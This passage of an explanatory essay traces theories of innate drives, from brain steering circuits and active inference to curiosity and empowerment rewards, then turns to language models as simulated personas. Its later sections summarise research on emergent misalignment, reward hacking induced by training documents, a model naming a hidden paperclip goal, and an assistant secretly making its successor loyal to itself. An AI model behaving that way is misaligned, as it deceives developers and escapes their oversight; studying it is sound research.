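| Father hides, lamp on | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

If the two kinds of event keep alternating, the father's weight approaches 1 and the lamp's approaches 0. The steering subsystem still contains no concept of a father or a blanket, but the baby's laughter is now connected to both.

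Adults also laugh at jokes, which involve no tickling and no visible threat. The same rule can produce this laughter because its inputs include the predictions of other assessors. An awkward remark among friends might raise a slight prediction of alarm along with a strong prediction of safety, and the laughter circuit responds to that mixture. A desire to pay off a debt could develop in a similar way, if thinking about being free of the debt comes to predict reactions like relief.

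According to Marblestone's Asterisk essay, researchers have found circuits for laughter in experiments with tickled rats. This supports the claim that laughter starts from hard-wired circuits, but it isn't evidence for an assessor that learns to predict laughter.

### Three groups of drives

Byrnes sorts the possible drives of a brain-like AI into three groups, one of which contains the drives that intelligence itself requires. He expects an AI that starts out knowing nothing to need curiosity (engineers already build versions of it into some learning programs). But curiosity has no particular direction, so an AI with only curiosity might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. It may also need a drive to attend to people, speech or technology, much as a human newborn's brainstem seems to direct attention to faces and voices. Byrnes thinks a designer could probably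 switch curiosity off later, because by then an AI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, would have learned that new information is useful.

He is unsure what else belongs in this group. The attention drive matters most for a learner that chooses where to look, rather than one trained on data an engineer has picked.

Another group contains the other drives people happen to have, from hunger and disgust to the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the social instincts, because some highly capable people seem to lack ordinary guilt and sympathy. They can make elaborate plans, and can answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. If he is right, an AI could become very capable without any concern for others, unless its designers worked out how such instincts function and built them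 in. But the argument has a gap, because Byrnes grants that these people have some social instincts, and they grew up among people who had the rest. A mind with none might have more trouble learning from others.

The last group contains everything else that a programmer could write into a reward function. A company might reward its AI for raising a bank balance, a drive that no animal has. Byrnes expects this would work well until the AI became clever enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank. The group could also include a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, although nobody knows how to write one. Byrnes thinks some drives in this group might be very good for safety, if people can find them.

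Byrnes uses MuZero, a program that learns to play games, to show that motives don't appear out of nowhere. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. It would be like the agent from the two rooms with the same reward behind every door. This is a good argument about programs whose preferences can only come from reward, but it doesn't show that a network trained to imitate people would be just as aimless. Byrnes limits his account to AI that learns in the way he thinks brains do.

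### Earlier versions of the idea

Marblestone had reached part of this view before he read Byrnes. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain has many specialised cost functions (also called loss functions), and that evolution shaped each one to train some part of the cortex in what the animal needs to learn.

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman had already described a working example in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012). Marblestone explains their computer model in the Asterisk essay. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one object makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the system can learn from these events what hands look like. Given an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can then learn to tell where a person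 is looking. An infant who can follow a caretaker's gaze can learn what the caretaker is attending to.

The model supports an important part of Byrnes's account, because a crude signal teaches a concept that the signal doesn't contain. But the system learns only what things are. It could learn to follow a person's gaze and still have no preference about anything it saw.

### What the anatomy shows

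In 2023, research groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted its cells by which genes were active in them. In one of these studies, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The cortex and the other learning centres are mostly made up of a smaller set of types. Neuroscientists had once expected the cortex to have the greatest variety of cells, and one estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

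Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. They describe the number of cell types in a region, T, as a power of its number of neurons, N:

T = c × N^a,

where c is a constant. The exponent a is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To see the difference, suppose that the exponents were 0.25 and 1.25. A learning region with 16 times as many neurons as another would have only twice as many cell types, whereas a steering region with 16 times as many neurons would have 32 times as many types. A learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge a neural network. By contrast, a system of special-purpose rules needs new parts for each new rule.

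This is what one would expect if Byrnes were right, but it doesn't settle whether the steering subsystem teaches. Chen and Macosko themselves give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit coordinates dozens of muscles and keeps food out of the airway. Much of the variety might serve such reflexes rather than reward. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, so their interpretation isn't independent of his, although the atlases are.

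Experiments that stimulate particular cells give more direct evidence about drives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering subsystem can produce thirst, itch or nausea. Chen and Macosko also cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that hard-wired regions can trigger even complicated social emotions, but they do not show how a person's brain comes to produce shame on the right occasions.

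Some evidence also supports multiple training signals. Marblestone reports in the Asterisk essay that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and that each kind sends signals to its own part of the fly's centre for learning. Songbirds provide evidence that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the reward depends on a learned memory and on the situation, which is roughly what Byrnes's theory requires.

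The thought assessors are still conjecture. Byrnes predicts they are mainly in and around the striatum, but nobody has traced the full circuit for a human social instinct from a learned concept to an innate reaction and back. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

### The likeness to the triune brain

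This view will remind many neuroscientists of the *triune brain*, a discredited theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that the brain evolved in three layers, starting with a reptilian core, then a layer for emotion, and finally the rational neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three about half a billion years ago.

Byrnes calls the triune theory "rubbish" but admits that his model resembles it. He replies that both of his subsystems are ancient and evolved together, and that even insects seem to have both. Chen and Macosko add that the division is based on what the parts compute, not on which came first or which is nobler. These points answer the charge that his model repeats the triune theory's evolutionary mistake.

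The old theory also made a psychological claim, that reason holds animal urges in check, and this is harder to give up. Byrnes thinks that the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part theory, still makes this mistake by locating hunger in the old brain and the wish to understand the universe in the new one. On Byrnes's account, both motives start in the steering subsystem. If that is right, an engineer couldn't make an AI safe by copying only the cortex and expecting it to want nothing but knowledge.

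### Whether genes can specify a value

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, generalizes the problem of learned concepts in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He argues that genes can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status, because nobody could predict which neurons will represent those thoughts. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees has the same difficulty, because they can't write code before training that finds the AI's concept of a tree and counts how many trees it believes there are. Genes can specify a detector for cute faces, because it can connect to cells in the retina, whose position is predictable. Turner infers that the hard-wired machinery behind human values must be fairly simple.

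One reply is that a concept might reliably form in much the same place in everyone's brain. For example, the concept of a person might form near the areas that recognise shapes. Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person. If caring about others depended on that circuit, blind people should care less, and they don't. Turner first put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, later raised it to about 8%, and then lowered it to 3%.

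These numbers look too low if indirect routes count. A reader commenting on Turner's essay describes "proxy matching", in which a simple innate circuit overlaps with a learned one long enough to train it, then gives way to it. Imprinting in goslings would be an example. Another commenter points out that animals regulated hunger and mating long before they had large brains, so genes can also set goals in terms of signals from the body. Turner might not count either route as *specifying* a concept, and much of the disagreement seems to be about what that word means. He and Byrnes agree that genes have to work through cues and bodily reactions that usually accompany the thing that matters.

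Turner's argument is part of *shard theory*, which he developed with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. According to the theory, human values are a collection of shards.

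Shard theory still needs something built in to make a smile rewarding, although it is sometimes presented as a rival to built-in motivation. It does cast doubt on inferring a person's values from a list of their drives, since two people with the same drives could acquire quite different shards.

*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. If people's values are partly heritable, genes must influence them somehow, but the influence could be indirect. Someone whose genes make disapproval especially painful might become more conventional, although no gene refers to convention. Heritability therefore counts against the idea that values come entirely from experience, but neither Turner nor Byrnes believes that idea.

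Turner's comparison between genes and programmers also has a limit, because a programmer can wait until the AI has learned what a tree is and then search the network for the concept, whereas genes can't inspect a finished brain. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, since the programmer would have millions of concepts to examine and the AI would keep changing as it learned. These practical obstacles are serious, but they differ from the one genes face.

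### Motives that don't work by reward

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, questions an assumption that Byrnes and Turner share. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argues that a built-in mechanism can give an animal a goal without any reward for achieving it. Such a mechanism works like a reflex, except that it produces a new motive instead of a movement.

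A kitten, for instance, might have a circuit that responds to any small moving thing by adding "catch it" to the kitten's goals. The kitten then uses whatever it knows about string, chairs and its own paws to try to catch the thing. It needn't expect food or pleasure, and the circuit needn't record whether the chase succeeded. Natural selection could have preserved the circuit because kittens that chased things grew into better hunters, even though no kitten chases things in order to become a better hunter.

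This is compatible with Hume's view, since a kitten with the goal prefers catching the string to missing it, and with part of Byrnes's account, because his steering subsystem includes circuits that act without training anything. But it undermines the inference from "something must be built in" to "a reward function must be built in". In principle, an experiment could distinguish the two designs by stopping the reward. The habit should fade if the kitten chases string because chasing has brought reward, but if a fixed circuit creates the goal, the kitten should start again whenever the string moves.

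Sloman's mechanism has more trouble when goals conflict. A kitten that sees a string and smells a dog needs some way to choose between chasing and hiding. A fixed order of priority would handle the cases that came up often in its ancestors' lives. Reward helps in unfamiliar cases because it gives the options a common score that experience can adjust. An animal could easily have both, with fixed triggers starting its play and reward shaping what it does later.

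## The view that prediction, curiosity or control is drive enough

Byrnes expects a brain to need a long list of built-in drives, and Sloman's fixed triggers would make the list longer. Other researchers think one general-purpose drive could replace most of it. The main candidates are drives to predict one's own sensations, to learn, and to keep control over what happens next. If one of these were enough, a designer wouldn't have to build in desires for food, friendship or music, because the agent would acquire them through the general drive. That drive would still have to be built in, so the dispute is mostly about how much must be innate.

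### Acting to make predictions come true

The most ambitious proposal is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *active inference*. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either change it or act to make it come true. For example, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking a glass of water, which is false until they make it true by picking up the glass and drinking. The theory therefore treats a preference as a kind of expectation about what one will sense.

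To choose an action, the agent estimates the *expected free energy* of each option and favours the lowest. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses a common form of it, which in simplified notation is

G(a) = −E[ln P\*(o)] − expected information gain.

Here o is what the agent observes after action a, and E is an average over the observations it predicts. P\*(o) is the probability of o according to the agent's preferences. The information gain is how much the observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs about something it can't see directly.

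A blackbird, for example, has preferences that give finding food a probability of 0.9 and finding none 0.1. The penalty for finding food is then −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the penalty for finding none is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The bird knows that a familiar bush has berries on 60% of days. A new bush has a 0.4 probability of being a kind that always has berries, and otherwise it is a kind that never does. The hidden fact is which kind the new bush is.

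| Action | Chance of food | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bush | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| New bush | 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The blackbird tries the new bush, although it is less likely to find food there. The bird learns which kind of bush it is in one visit, so it has nothing left to learn there the next day. If the bush was bare, its score is now 2.30 and the bird goes back to the familiar bush.

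The choice depends heavily on the 0.9. With preferences of 0.5 and 0.5, both outcomes would carry a penalty of 0.69 and the bird would care only about information. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point in general terms. Minimising free energy gives an agent beliefs that fit its surroundings even without preferences, but the agent needs preferences to also pursue outcomes that are good for it.

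### The dark room

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would seem to do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happens, but animals don't live like that. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that appealing to hunger doesn't solve this problem, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for someone lying there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

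Friston replied in a 2012 paper with Thornton and Clark that surprise depends on what the agent expected. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's own model. Suppose an animal's model gives an hour of silent darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 ordinary scenes. The dark hour has a surprise of 6.9 and each ordinary scene 4.6, so the animal leaves, even though the room never changes. Friston explains that some animals live in caves because evolution gave them models that assign caves a high probability.

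In the same conversation, Thornton worries that this is circular, since a suitable model can make any behaviour unsurprising. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where whatever survives counts as fit. Sun and Firestone develop the objection with an example from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain why people talk to themselves by saying they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation fits anything. The explanation "We dance because we predict that we won't stay still" seems to have the same fault.

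Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that these expectations are optimistic, such as expecting enough blood sugar even during a famine. Some are innate and have high *precision*, which is the confidence the brain gives them. As a simplified example, suppose an animal expects a blood-sugar level of 5 and the signal from its body indicates 3. If the expectation has nine times the weight of the signal, the animal's estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. That leaves a gap of 1.8, which the animal can close by eating. With the weights reversed, the estimate drops to 3.2 and the gap to 0.2, so the animal mostly accepts the low level and has little drive to eat.

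### Drives under another name?

An innate expectation of food that hunger can't correct looks very much like an innate drive. The mathematics supports this reading. *Active Inference with People* points out that the preference term is just expected reward, with the reward for each observation equal to ln P\*(o). In the blackbird's case, finding food has a reward of −0.11 and finding none a reward of −2.30. If the bird has those values before it learns anything about berries, they are the kind of drive Byrnes's argument requires. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* likewise gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection could have supplied.

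Engineers who build active inference agents have to supply the agents' preferences. The agent in *JAXbounce* (2026), which plays a game like Pong, tries to hit the ball because its designers gave it a preference for a collision signal close to 1. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) also reports that active inference often performs about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on standard tests.

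Under the theory, beliefs and desires are also the same sort of state. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, finds out that she isn't, and revises the expectation, so that something like a goal turns into something like a belief. This account is plausible for some ambitions but works less well for predictions that people hope are wrong. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagine someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions worked as goals, this expectation should make the person drink more.

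The formula for expected free energy can represent the drinker, who expects to drink too much but prefers not to, because it has separate probability distributions for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. But this brings back the distinction between belief and desire that the theory was supposed to remove.

Some of the theory's defenders rely on the information term instead. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues say that an agent trying to avoid surprise over the long run has to explore now, so it will leave the dark room even if surprise goes up for a while. They add that the information term follows from the mathematics and isn't an extra drive added by hand. Sun and Firestone reply by imagining a dark room where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. Most people would still want to leave it. Curiosity could explain that, but it less easily explains why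 someone replays a favourite song or why a dying patient finally takes an exciting trip, since neither will get much use out of better predictions.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the information term, a reward for curiosity, which can keep an agent exploring when the task itself offers no reward for long stretches. The simplest version rewards the agent whenever it wrongly predicts the next observation. A wrong prediction usually means that the agent has found something new, and the reward fades as the agent learns.

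The fault in this scheme is the *noisy TV problem*. An agent in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps collecting reward and has no reason to leave. This happens even if the agent knows the screen is random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a display with known randomness and finds that an agent rewarded for surprise keeps collecting reward even when it learns nothing about the world. For example, a display that picks one of four labels at random, with equal chances, produces 2 bits of surprise every time.

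In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *random network distillation*, which uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each picture the agent sees into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The error is large for pictures unlike any the agent has seen and shrinks as similar ones come up again. The method doesn't involve predicting the future, and the fixed network always gives the same numbers for the same picture, so the right answer never depends on chance. A television that jumps at random between twenty still pictures therefore gives little reward once the second network has learned all twenty.

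Burda and colleagues tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses dangerous rooms and fetches keys but earns few points along the way. Earlier learning programs had often scored nothing. Their program, which added the new bonus to the game's own points, was the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. DeepMind's Never Give Up later combined the bonus with a memory of what the agent had already seen in the current game. Its successor, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test in 2020.

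These programs were also rewarded with the game's points, so they don't show that curiosity is enough. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods still add curiosity to the task reward with a fixed weight tuned by hand. Random network distillation may not fully solve the noise problem either, because pure static never shows the same picture twice. Belikov's September 2026 research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, still lists novelty rewards among those that can leave an agent staring at noise.

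Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the error falls. If a visit to a new street cuts the error from 10 to 6, the reward is 4. If the agent watches static, the error stays at 10, so the reward is 0. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) treats this kind of improvement as part of what curiosity means, along with a model that keeps learning as the agent acts. However, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that mice enjoy highly variable sights and sounds whether or not they learn from them, which suggests that a taste for variety is a separate drive.

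The information term in active inference can also go wrong, depending on what counts as hidden. In the blackbird example, the hidden fact was the kind of bush, which one visit settled. Belikov considers an agent that throws a fair die and counts the result of each throw as a fact to discover. Every throw then adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the information term, no matter how many times the agent has thrown the die. Counting only what the agent learns about the die itself would prevent this, because an agent that knows the die is fair has nothing more to learn about it.

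### Keeping options open

A drive for control avoids the television in a different way, because the agent can't control the static. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposes a measure called *empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In symbols,

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. I is the information that the action carries about the next state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

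A robot in the middle of a grid can move to four neighbouring squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If its motors were so faulty that each move ended in a random square, its empowerment would be zero, however many squares it visited. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore tends to avoid corners, traps and breakdowns without having a separate drive against each.

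Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can badly underestimate control. In an example adapted from Belikov, a lamp lights after two button presses only if the presses differ. The first press has no visible effect, and an observer who knows only the second learns nothing about the lamp. Each press on its own has zero empowerment, but the pair controls the lamp completely and has an empowerment of 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over long sequences of actions solves this, but the number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length.

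Control may also conflict with learning. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which David Abel proved that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity. Plasticity is roughly how much an agent's observations can influence what it does. An agent that needs some of each has to balance them, and a drive for empowerment alone doesn't determine how much of each it should have.

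### Cannell's short list

Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that a drive for control and information explains most of human motivation. He argues that hunger, thirst and similar drives can't be the main signal that trains a whole brain, because they switch off once a person has eaten and drunk and so provide little training signal most of the time. A general drive can provide one at every moment. In his account, an infant gets some control by learning to move its limbs. Its parents' beliefs and moods also affect what happens to it, so the same drive leads it to learn how to influence them, and this grows into a concern for status. Money becomes attractive once a child learns what it can do. Long-term goals like saving the world then come from culture.

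Cannell makes exceptions for sexual attraction, altruism, fear and anger, which he thinks have their own innate circuits. But he would not count status, fun or most of the fear of death as innate drives. Simulated agents that try to keep their options open can learn to balance poles and even to walk, so the idea works for at least some skills.

Byrnes, who has argued with Cannell at length online, worries that an AI driven by curiosity might study clouds for ever. Rewarding learning progress doesn't remove this worry, because clouds aren't pure noise and there is always more to learn about them. Cannell answers that empowerment, the drive for control, gives an agent the direction that curiosity lacks, since nobody controls the clouds. He also argues that infants hear so much speech that any good learner would pick it up. The first answer seems right about clouds, but a pebble collector can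 rearrange pebbles in endless ways, so a drive for control wouldn't necessarily make an agent attend to people either.

Byrnes also doubts that a baby could know what will empower it. Whether lock picks add to someone's options, for example, depends on whether that person will be in a city or on a mountain. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that bats have a specific drive to flap. Cannell replies that a general drive would produce flapping in a body with long wings and flailing in a body with short arms. Neither has tested this, and Byrnes says he hasn't checked whether bats raised alone flap as much. A simulation that gave both bodies the same general drive could help.

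Another of Byrnes's arguments is harder to answer. If two learners have identical bodies and the same general drive, but one also gets a small reward for standing up, that one will probably learn to walk sooner and more reliably. Evolution would then have had a good reason to add specific drives even where a general one would eventually have been enough, and the stepping movements of newborn babies look like a sign that it did.

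Byrnes and Cannell hold fairly close views. Byrnes once guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell found that reasonable. Cannell also thinks that a general drive would be enough to make an AI powerful but not to make it safe. They mainly disagree about how much of human life the code beyond a general drive explains.

### Hunger without a hunger drive

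Empowerment has its own version of the noisy television, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". An agent that finds a switch with hundreds of settings can keep flipping it forever, because each flip has a predictable effect and there are always many to choose from. An agent with a notebook can fill it with random symbols. Two agents can reward each other by swapping meaningless messages, provided each replies predictably. Belikov thinks a better reward probably can't solve this on its own. People enjoy video games too, but they eventually stop playing because they run out of food, energy or money.

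He therefore proposes changing the agent's world. In his planned experiment, predators hunt prey and every action uses energy. Low energy makes movements weaker and adds random error to them. One version sets the size of the error to −ln(e/e_max), up to a limit, where e is the energy left and e_max is a full store. The error is 0 with a full store, 0.69 with half and 2.30 with a tenth. Food restores energy but brings no reward. A predator that seeks control would still have a reason to eat, because low energy reduces its control over its own body.

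The experiment would test this by adding a controllable toy and a noisy screen. Belikov wants to measure how long the agents spend on toys and how low their energy gets before they head for prey. If they feed themselves reliably, that would be good evidence for Cannell's view, because a general drive and a body that weakens would have produced behaviour that looks like hunger. Belikov presents this as a plan, without results, and expects that more capable systems may need several complementary rewards, along with memory and communication.

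Even if prediction, curiosity or control is enough to drive an agent, the agent has to discover that food restores its strength before it becomes too weak to find any. A newborn mammal can't fail thousands of times and start again, as a simulated predator can, but its innate hunger makes it suckle on its first day without first having to learn what food does.

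## The view that motives can be learned from human text

Language models are the strongest challenge to the claim that motives must be built in. Developers train a language model to predict text, without building in hunger or a desire for control. After some further training, it can haggle over a price, refuse to forge a signature or spend hours repairing a program. If it learned the motives for this behavior from human text, then a network can acquire motives without innate drives.

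### How a prediction becomes an action

*Imitative learning* means training a model to predict what people wrote or did, so that its predictions can serve as its own outputs. For example, a network given the text "I'm cold, so I'm going to" might assign a probability of 0.6 to "put on my coat", 0.25 to "shut the window", and the rest to thousands of other endings. During training, these probabilities are only a forecast of what a person would do. When somebody later uses the network, a program turns the forecast into the system's own behavior by picking an ending according to the probabilities and adding it to the text. The network then predicts what comes after that.

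The coat comes from Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. Byrnes doesn't think that finishing the sentence amounts to having a goal. But if engineers let the network operate tools, such as the controls of a heating system, the same expectations can produce real goal-seeking. People who can't find their coat tend to try something else, so a network that predicts them well will try something else too. That is a large part of what agency requires. (Some researchers want to keep the predictions and prevent this step.)

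Byrnes argues that brains work very differently from language models. Someone who has seen a play five times can predict the next line perfectly without saying it. Speaking the line takes commands to the tongue and throat, which a prediction of what the actor will say doesn't contain. People do copy each other, but on Byrnes's account they do so because they want to, perhaps out of admiration, and that desire comes from their drives. A language model can copy people without such a desire because its predictions and outputs are the same kind of thing.

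Friston's theory of active inference is almost the opposite claim about brains, since it treats an action as a prediction that the body makes true. But the theory still has to distinguish expecting to hear a line from expecting to say it, because people in an audience can expect an actor's next line without saying it themselves.

### Many characters

Human text comes from people who want different things, so a network that predicts all of it has to learn many sets of motives. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, developed this idea in the 2022 essay "Simulators" and compared the network to a simulator, which can run a character without sharing the character's goals. For example, a network can write a murderer's convincing confession without wanting anyone dead. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a plain introduction to the subject, recommends the essay alongside newer work from the AI company Anthropic.

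*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, divides training into two phases. During *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a huge collection of text, and so learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The network continued the story by having David, who secretly wants the job himself, write a lukewarm reference. To write that, it had to keep track of what David wanted. During *post-training*, developers adjust the network's answers in conversations, which refines one particular character, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character.

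Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's model Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal. Claude went on to name the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. More likely, the network knew that the Assistant was an AI and picked a secret that AIs in its training text tend to have. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view, calls human-like behaviour the default and adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

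It is less clear whether the character is the only source of agency. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to serve them, or it might be more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their model describes the network. A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* asks whether much more reinforcement learning would distort the character or create agency outside it. The character's motives already matter to the question of drives, though, because the Assistant's decisions have real effects, such as a charge to someone's card when it decides to book a flight.

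### One bad habit

If training selects a character, teaching the Assistant a single bad habit should change much more than that habit. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.98 that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 0.02 that it is a saboteur. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of answers, and a saboteur in 80%. Each training answer with a hole multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 0.80/0.02 = 40. After one such answer the probability of a saboteur is 0.45, and after two it is 0.97. Saboteurs probably also give dangerous medical advice, so that becomes more likely even though nobody trained the network on medicine. Real training changes weights and doesn't do this calculation, but under the persona model it should have a similar effect.

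Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect and called it *emergent misalignment*. An AI is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users intend, often harmfully. Nature Asia's press release on the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the main figures. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks until it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of them, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

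*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, a model that was asked for quick ways to make money listed robbing a bank first. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model was given no bad answers to imitate, only higher scores when its own answers were wrong. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Rewards carry little information, as Turing noted, so it would be surprising if scores alone had taught the model a villainous personality, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already in the model.

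The researchers also examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which match a recognisable idea. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Because these interventions changed the models' behaviour, they are more convincing evidence than a correlation.

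The features seem to come from human stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

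The effect of training on a bad answer depends as much on what the answer implies about the character giving it as on the answer itself. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, the model can learn to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. In the example above, an honest programmer would also supply a security hole if asked for one, so the hole is no longer evidence of a saboteur. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their models learned *reward hacking*, scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose, and became misaligned in other ways too. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad removed the wider misalignment.

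The size of the effect is harder to measure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but peculiar material. Training on unpopular tastes in art led to misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers, and training on toilet humour in 4.5%. So part of the effect may come from any unusual training that weakens a model's earlier good habits, without the model adopting a villainous character. That can't easily explain why adjusting a toxic-persona feature increases or decreases the behaviour, but a reported misalignment rate of 5% may not be strong evidence of a distinct effect.

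### Training on descriptions

In those experiments, the models learned from bad answers or from reward for giving them. More surprisingly, a description alone can change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude. In one set Claude often engages in reward hacking, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss the behaviour but don't demonstrate it.

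Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about cheating and fell to 3.5% after those about honesty. In Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. One model in the series showed no increase, which they couldn't explain. The documents therefore changed the models' tendencies, but realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects and weakened the others.

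In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough experiment. They trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic texts showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high for one network, and behaving well for the other.

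The researchers then told each network that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, first for situations the synthetic documents covered and then for situations they didn't.

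| Training text | Covered situations | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
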